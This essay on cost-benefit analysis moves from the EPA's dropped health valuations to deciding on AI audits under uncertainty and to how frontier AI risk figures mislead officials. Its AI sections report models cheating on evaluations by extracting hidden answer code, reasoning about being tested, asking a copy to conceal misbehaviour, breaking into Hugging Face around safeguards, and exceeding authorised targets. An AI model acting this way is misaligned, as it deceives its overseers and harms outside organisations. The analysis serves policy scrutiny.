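The EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the public health benefits of air regulations with a rule on pollution from new gas-burning turbines at power plants, released on 12 January, according to Harvard EELP's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). The agency would still report tonnes of pollution, but not deaths, "until the Agency is confident enough in the modeling" (quoted in Carrier Management, 2026).

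The agency gave several reasons. It thought its past figures had given the public a false sense of precision, especially now that the air is cleaner and the effects of further cuts are less certain. It said it should have published ranges instead of single figures. It questioned whether cuts below the national air quality standards bring any benefit, since people take those standards as the line between clean and unacceptable air. It also objected that, for many rules, most of the benefits given a dollar value came from cutting pollutants the rules did not target. The EPA's press secretary said the agency was still considering the effects on health, according to GBH's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026).

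*How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, from the Washington economic research institute Resources for the Future, answers these reasons one by one. The EPA had published ranges and sensitivity tests for decades, and its scientific advisers and the National Academies had repeatedly reviewed and supported its methods. The air quality standards are policy decisions, and studies have found that particles kill people at levels below them, with no safe threshold. The institute also points out that the agency gave only six lines to the uncertainty in its costs and still published the costs in dollars.

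That last point is the most damaging. If uncertainty were a good reason to leave out a figure, it would apply to costs as well as benefits. And if the agency objected to having published single figures instead of ranges, it could have published a range. Leaving the figure blank makes it count as exactly zero in any total, which is more precise than anything the agency had published before.

In 2024 the EPA estimated that a stricter standard for fine particles would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths in 2032 and bring net benefits of up to $46 billion that year. According to Resources for the Future, lower mortality from particles and ozone has made up most of the benefits of all federal regulation for decades.

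The EPA estimated that the turbine rule would cost industry about $22.6 million a year, according to Health Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution’s Health Impacts Dropped from EPA Assessments*. At the agency's old value of $11.7 million per life, the rule would break even if it prevented two deaths a year. The EPA could have published that figure without claiming to know how many people the rule would save. It could have done the same for the Biden administration's much stricter proposal, and readers could then have asked how many deaths the weaker rule would allow. Joe Goffman, who ran the agency's air office under Biden, complained that the change keeps this kind of information from the public, according to Bloomberg Law's *Move to Mute Air Rule Health Costs Eases Deregulation*.

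For Martyn's Law, the Home Office priced only a side effect, less shoplifting and burglary, and not the protection from terrorism that is the law's purpose. This was odder than the EPA's objection to pricing a rule's side effects.

People have argued for decades about how much weight officials should give to benefits without a price. While drafting the 2003 Circular A-4, OMB proposed telling agencies not to use such benefits as "trump cards" against a large measured result. Center for Effective Government's *Comments on OMB's Guidelines for Cost-Benefit Analysis* objected that officials already "essentially ignored" these benefits. Twenty years later, Kenkel complained that the draft 2023 revision departed from standard practice in treating them. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* notes that the final 2023 text kept a warning that an analysis might not adequately summarize net benefits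 if important effects were unpriced. The Trump administration has withdrawn that text.

An agency assessing an AI rule has a better excuse than the EPA for not putting a monetary value on a benefit, because it doesn't have decades of health studies to draw on. But as with the EPA, readers can't tell from the total whether officials had no evidence or ignored what they had. Officials should at least write "unknown" in the benefits column and leave the net total blank.

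### Choosing without a single probability

Some decision rules don't require a single probability. To compare them, suppose a government is considering a law that makes frontier developers pass an independent audit before they release a model. The alternatives are to pass no law or to ban new frontier models for ten years.

The table shows invented losses over ten years, in billions of dollars. Audits cost $10 billion, and the ban costs $800 billion because people lose the benefits of better AI. A catastrophe costs $1,000 billion, and only the ban is certain to prevent it.

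| What turns out to be true | No rule | Audits | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model has a dangerous fault | 0 | 10 | 800 |
| A model has a fault that auditors would find | 1,000 | 10 | 800 |
| A model has a fault that auditors would miss | 1,000 | 1,010 | 800 |

Break-even analysis compares the first two columns. Audits are better than no rule if there is more than a 1% chance of a fault that auditors would find.

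Under **maximin**, officials choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome costs $1,000 billion with no rule, $1,010 billion with audits and $800 billion with the ban, so they choose the ban. If a ban is politically impossible and officials rule it out, they choose no rule, because audits might not prevent a catastrophe and the government would have paid for them as well. But if officials are sure that auditors would find any fault, they can delete the last row and would then choose audits.

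Sunstein examined this rule in *Maximin* (2020) and thought it a terrible idea for most regulation, because officials who follow it may give up enormous benefits to avoid a remote danger. He described conditions in which it could make sense. The worst case may be both very bad and fairly likely, or unlikely but so bad that its expected loss is still large. In those situations, ordinary cost-benefit analysis would also support acting, so maximin adds little. It matters more when the risk has a fat tail, or when officials can't assign probabilities at all. (In Lohn's terms, the Belief in a catastrophe is then close to 0 and the Plausibility close to 1.)

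Even then, Sunstein advises caution if avoiding the worst case is very expensive or would rule out a "miracle", an unlikely but extraordinary gain. AI may offer such a gain, for example by leading to cures for common diseases. This makes the case for the ban much weaker than it appears in the table, but hardly affects the case for audits, which would delay a cure by weeks or months.

The precautionary principle has stronger and weaker versions. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a mild one, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This answers the objection that audits should wait for proof of danger. But officials still have to decide whether audits are cost-effective, which requires the estimate of benefit they couldn't make.

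A stronger version of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on the developer, who may not release a model until someone has shown that it is safe. An audit then works as a licence, and a model stays off the market if the auditors are unsure. Because so little can be proved about a new model, this could amount to a ban. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein objected that strong precaution forbids every choice, because inaction has dangers too. If a ban delays a cancer drug, people die who could have been saved, so the ban has not been proved safe either.

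The philosopher Stephen Gardiner built on John Rawls to propose a narrower version in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He would apply maximin only when officials have little basis for assigning probabilities, care relatively little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and face unacceptable outcomes under the other options. The second condition is the hardest to meet for AI, because someone dying of a disease that better AI could help cure would not be content without it, even if a healthy person in a rich country might be.

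**Robustness** means choosing an option that does reasonably well whichever row turns out to be true. One way to measure it is to find how much worse each option is than the best option in the same row. Having no rule can be as much as $990 billion worse (in the second row), and the ban can be as much as $800 billion worse (in the first). Audits are never more than $210 billion worse, so they do best on this test. They remain the best choice until their cost reaches $400 billion, so officials don't need a precise figure for the cost of delay.

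Researchers at RAND developed a fuller version of this approach, which Lempert, Popper and Bankes described in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). They run each policy through many simulated futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, and change the policy to deal with them. Here audits fail when auditors miss the fault, so the government might give auditors more time with the model or require a second team to check the first team's work.

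The robustness test has a weakness, because it counts every row, however far-fetched. Suppose someone adds a row in which the only danger comes from the audit itself, because an auditor leaks a model to criminals who cause the catastrophe. In that row the loss is $1,010 billion with audits and zero with no rule, so audits can now be $1,010 billion worse than the best option, and the test selects the ban. Officials could strike out the row as too unlikely, but that would be a judgement about probability, which the test was meant to avoid.

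**Keeping options open** has extra value when a choice is irreversible and people expect to learn more. The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed this for the decision to develop wilderness that nobody could later restore. Suppose audits cost $10 billion over ten years and would bring $15 billion in benefits if they work and nothing if they don't. A government that commits to all ten years needs to be at least 67% confident that audits work. If it can instead spend the first $2 billion on a two-year trial and stop if audits prove useless, it needs to be only 29% confident.

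| | Audits work | Audits don't work | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit for ten years | Gain of $5bn | Loss of $10bn | 67% |
| Two-year trial, then decide | Gain of $5bn | Loss of $2bn | 29% |

With a trial, officials still have to defend a probability, but a lower one. The approach can also support delay, because money spent on compliance can't be recovered and a company that moves abroad may not return. But a catastrophe is harder to reverse than either, which is a reason to start the trial early.

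Waiting for information helps only if it arrives before the harm. Two years leaves little time to train auditors, but AI can change a lot in that period. A government might therefore start by auditing a few of the most capable models, under a law that sets an end date for the audits and specifies what results would justify renewing them.

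## When does a risk figure for frontier AI mislead?

Whether officials publish a best guess or run a trial of audits, they will depend on figures from the people who test frontier models. A figure can accurately describe the test that produced it and still mislead an official who uses it to justify a rule. Officials can detect most of the ways this happens by asking seven questions, which apply equally to reassuring and alarming figures.

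### Will the figure outlast the rule?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how long a cyber task a model can complete without help, measuring length by the time a human expert would need. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

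In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. Martyn's Law gives venues at least 24 months to prepare. Over that period, a length of 16 minutes would grow to about two hours at the slower rate and about nine hours at the faster one.

AISI soon tested two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and both did much better than either estimated trend predicted. On every attempt, Mythos Preview completed all six tasks in AISI's collection that take an expert eight hours or more. Even on the faster trend, models would have reached eight-hour tasks about two years after Sonnet 4.5, but Mythos Preview did so in less than one.

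Harder tests also go out of date quickly. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences, and that models solved it the first time AISI used it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Testers were evaluating Sol in June 2026, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September. A 0% success rate for OpenAI's best model in early summer would therefore have been wrong by autumn.

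Experiments on people take longer than tests on models, so their results are more out of date when they are published. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. Some could use language models and the others had only the internet. About 5% of those with language models and 7% of those without completed the core tasks, a difference that chance easily explains. A later analysis estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced the novices' chance of success or more than doubled it.

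AISI found a much larger effect on written work. Non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. Both results can be true because writing a protocol is easier than carrying it out. But the trial shows only what novices gained from mid-2025 models, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial of 2026 models.

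A risk figure can mislead once newer models have outdated the evidence behind it. The International AI Safety Report first came out in January 2025, and by October the researchers behind it had decided that a yearly report was too slow, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. An impact assessment has to last longer than a year. It can at least state, beside each figure, the newest model the figure is based on and the test result that would make it obsolete.

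### How did the testers keep score?

METR, a research non-profit, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of software task that the model completes in half of its attempts. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon and got three different figures, because the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

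| How METR counted attempts that involved cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that at 11.3 hours, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both. METR did not consider any of the three measurements robust. It instead used other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

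The best way to count cheating by a model depends on what the figure is for. A stolen answer is a failure to an employer who wants a week of programming done, but to an official assessing whether the model could get round its controls, it is evidence that the model could. It doesn't show that the model can do 270 hours of work without cheating.

Suppose a law required extra security for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. Sol would be exempt under METR's usual method but covered under the other two. Under the usual method, cheating would also make a model more likely to be exempt, because each cheating attempt counts as a failure and lowers its measured time horizon.

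The software around a model can matter just as much, so a score quoted without its set-up is incomplete. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar puzzle environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with one software layer and 62.7% with the test's neutral one, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

### Could the record contain the event?

California's economists forecast cybercrime by extending the FBI's figures for seven kinds of crime. Before 2026, no series of losses, including the FBI's, contained a case of an AI developer's own agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) breaking into an outside company. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during internal security tests. They communicated through unauthorised channels and worked around safeguards, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*.

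No growth rate could have predicted this attack from the record, because the record held no earlier cases and zero multiplied by any rate is still zero. Murray and colleagues' model of AI-assisted cybercrime would also have missed the attack, because it covers only human attackers.

A record with no events is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If an event happens at random 0.6 times a year, or about once every 20 months, there is still a 5% chance of seeing none in five years. That calculation also assumes the rate stayed the same throughout. But for most of the years before 2026, no AI agent was good enough at hacking to break into a well-run company, so the lack of such break-ins in those years is no evidence that more capable agents are safe.

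The attack could now distort forecasts in the other direction, making the risk look too high. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* mentions several hacking incidents involving AI agents in 2026. An analyst who extrapolated from the rise from zero to several would project an alarming increase based on a single unusual year, after which developers had good reason to change their tests.

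### Does the figure compare the world with and without the rule?

An impact assessment needs an estimate of how much a rule would change risk, but most published figures describe a level of risk. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi praises Anthropic's August 2026 report for covering both the absolute risk from its models and the marginal risk, which is the risk they add given that other companies' models exist.

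Marginal risk, the risk that one model adds to those already available, can be badly misleading when assessing a rule that covers a whole industry. Suppose five companies sell models that give attackers the same help, and a catastrophe has a 1% chance if at least one of these models is available. If any one company withdrew its model, attackers would use another, so each company could truthfully report a marginal risk of zero. An official who added up the five reports would conclude that regulation could achieve nothing, although a rule that bound all five companies could remove the whole 1%.

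AISI's result for Zero Energy is also a level. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no security staff to respond to an attack. A minister who wanted to require safeguards would also need the success rate with them switched on, and one who wanted to require security staff would need a test on a network that staff were defending. AISI also didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. According to Help Net Security, a senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

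### What changes once people know the score?

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model will go beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did.

This may be a real improvement. If so, the company fixed at least part of the problem without a new rule, and that improvement belongs in the baseline. An official who had used the 48% to estimate the rule's benefit would then have overstated that benefit.

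The model may also have become better at recognising tests. METR had seen Sol reason about the evaluation it was in, and OpenAI had told METR of incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR wrote that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. A score of 0% fits both explanations, and METR thinks that telling them apart requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which an official reading a launch announcement doesn't have.

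Attackers also react to regulation. If a rule stops 80% of the attacks carried out with regulated models, but half of the attackers it stops switch to an unregulated model that works just as well, the rule prevents only 40% of the attacks. An assessment that ignored this switching would put the benefit at twice its true value.

### Who gains from the answer?

Between August and October 2026, Anthropic let METR examine its internal data and interview its researchers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear answers. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

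It is hard to say which answer would have suited Anthropic. Investors may pay more for a company whose products are improving quickly, but regulators may restrict one whose AI is speeding up its own development. An assessor who knows that a source has an interest in a figure therefore can't always tell which way to adjust it.

A good test of a risk figure is whether someone with the opposite interest could check it. Outsiders mostly can't check METR's work on Anthropic. METR chose its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He may be right, but outsiders then have to trust METR. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though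 it relies on AI companies for access to their models.

OpenAI also had to approve METR's post about Sol before METR could publish it. METR changed none of its conclusions as a result, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Some sources gain from a high figure, such as charities that raise money by warning about AI and firms that sell audits. A public body may also be repeating an interested party's number. On 30 November 2026, AISI's leaders warned the British prime minister in a letter that AI could greatly speed up its own development in 2027. Inc. Russia reports that much of the letter's data came from the developers' own estimates, such as Anthropic's claim that Claude did most of the work in 26% of its research tasks.

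Who pays the evaluators of AI models is becoming a political question. An Illinois law will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors. According to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026), a draft federal bill that Anthropic shared privately with lawmakers would let companies pay the evaluators who check their models. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of the draft. A source with a stake in the result can still be right, as the California Chamber of Commerce's consultants were about the growth rate.

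### Does "catastrophe" mean the same thing in both places?

California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk to include a cyberattack that a frontier model carries out without meaningful human oversight, if it does more than $1 billion of damage. thezvi notes that the core threats in Anthropic's August 2026 report are autonomy, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. They don't include cyberattacks, apparently because a cyberattack alone would not be catastrophic enough. So a company could truthfully rate every core threat in its report as "low" while its model posed a high risk of catastrophe under California's definition.

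The probability can change greatly with how the event is defined. For 2050, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 62% chance of an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, but only a 1% to 5% chance of one that kills over a tenth of the world's people. An official who used the 1% to 5% estimate for a rule aimed at the smaller kind of event would understate the risk by a factor of 12 to 62.

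### What an assessor can learn from "low"

Developers rarely give a probability of catastrophe in their system cards (the documents they publish with new models) or risk reports. They describe the risk in words or state whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic described the risk of its models sabotaging people's work as "very low, but not fully negligible" in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which covered the summer of 2025. In August 2026 it raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

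The change shows that the company has become more worried, but not by how much. If "low" covers everything from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the expected loss from a $10 trillion catastrophe could be anywhere from $1 billion to $100 billion. The probability could rise tenfold and still be called "low".

A correct rating can rest on poor evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research as "very low". METR (2026) agreed with the rating but thought Anthropic's report did not support it. Part of the evidence was a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the rating on the report alone, but it agreed because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model couldn't do the work.

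A threshold is more precise than words, but it can hide how close a company is to crossing it. Anthropic has a threshold for the point at which AI lets it make two years of progress in one. By then, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

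The private version of the report was less certain. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), its central estimate was just below 2, and it said that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. A reader who learns only that a company's factor is below 2 can't tell whether it is 1.1 or 1.97, and at 1.97 the company may cross the threshold within weeks.

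Jackson and colleagues point out that the law offers little guidance, since the EU's code of practice for AI developers calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it. They add that qualitative analysis is hard to use for setting thresholds, ranking safeguards or comparing policies.

Risk reports are still useful for the baseline, because they describe what a company already does without the rule. They also record failures. Anthropic's August report disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. That disclosure is more useful to an assessor than a risk rating of "low", because it shows how long a safeguard can fail before anyone notices, which is directly relevant to what outside inspections might achieve.

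### What a rough figure can still do

Rough figures can be used for ranking when they all rest on the same assumptions. AISI limited every model to 2.5 million tokens (small chunks of text) per cyber task, which understates what all the models can do but allows a fair comparison. In Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 to succeed, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. The $168 figure is not a reliable estimate of what a real attack would cost, but an attack would probably cost less with the newer model.

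Policies can be ranked the same way. If two safeguards cost the same and one removes 30% of a risk while the other removes 10%, the first is better whether the risk is 0.1% or 10%. A ranking is less reliable when a shared assumption affects the options differently, as METR's rule on cheating did for Sol.

Testing a rough figure can also show which input the result depends on most. METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's test scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only uncertainty in the scores. Brinsa reports that other assumptions about how hard the tasks were gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Repeating the same tests would therefore do little to narrow the range without finding out how hard the tasks really are. AISI's estimated doubling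 time of 4.7 months is sturdier in one respect, because leaving out any single model moved it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

Even a range that wide can rule out an extreme claim. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, as The Indian Express reports. METR thought the models could be improving at most about three times as fast, as Rodriguez reports, which would rule out the claim that one year brought 12 years of progress. Productivity can rise more than the pace of progress because a researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon still has to wait for the results, and the experiment may fail.

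Numbers can expose a disagreement that a word like "low" would conceal. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was "low", but thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold that Anthropic said they had not reached. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

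There is a similar argument about time horizons, the length of task that models can handle. METR updated its measurements in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, a news article that cites another outlet, that the length was now doubling about every 3.6 months. Naam replies in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's data on real work inside the company show much slower growth between June and October.

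Both could be right, because METR's trend comes mostly from tasks a computer can mark, and real research is messier. METR's own results fit this explanation. When it asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An official can therefore ask which kind of work a particular harm requires, without deciding whose chart is better. Breaking into a network gives an attacker quick feedback on what worked, so METR's trend is probably a better guide to hacking than to original research.

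### Would it be worse to leave the number out?

Anthropic's August report is good evidence for the view that companies and officials should publish doubtful numbers. The company had an estimate close to two but said publicly only that it was below two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, and it was clearly right. Defenders of numbers argue from cases like this that when a figure is missing, readers supply their own, often zero, and that nobody can correct a figure they have never seen.

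Suppose officials are considering two rules that cost $1 billion each. One would prevent $3 billion of harm and the other $0.3 billion, but the officials don't know which is which. They adopt a rule if its estimated benefit is above its cost. Estimates are equally likely to be too high or too low.

| What the officials have | What they do | Expected net gain |
|---|---|---|
| No estimate, which they read as zero | Reject both rules | $0 |
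| No estimate, so they toss a coin for each rule | Adopt each rule half the time | $0.65bn |
| Estimates that are ten times too high or too low | Adopt each rule half the time | $0.65bn |
| Estimates that are twice too high or too low | Adopt only the good rule | $2bn |

A number is worth publishing as a guide to the decision if its likely error is smaller than the distance between the estimate and the break-even point. In this example, the good rule's benefit is three times its cost. A twofold error would still leave the estimated benefit above the cost, but a tenfold error could easily put it below, so an estimate with tenfold errors is worth no more than a coin toss. The defenders are still right that a bad estimate is better than a blank that officials read as zero.

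Anthropic's speedup estimate, with a plausible range of roughly 1.1 to 3, is precise enough for most purposes, but not for deciding whether the company has crossed a threshold of exactly 2. Estimates of extinction risk are usually too uncertain to show whether a rule's benefits exceed its costs. College graduates' answers differed by a factor of 600,000 depending on how the question was asked, and few rules are so far from breaking even that a difference of that size wouldn't change the result.

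Correcting a figure also requires that other people can see how it was calculated. The Chamber's consultants could find California's error because the agency had published its inputs and method. Readers of METR's report know that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, but most of the best evidence is blacked out, so they couldn't find a mistake like California's if METR had made one.
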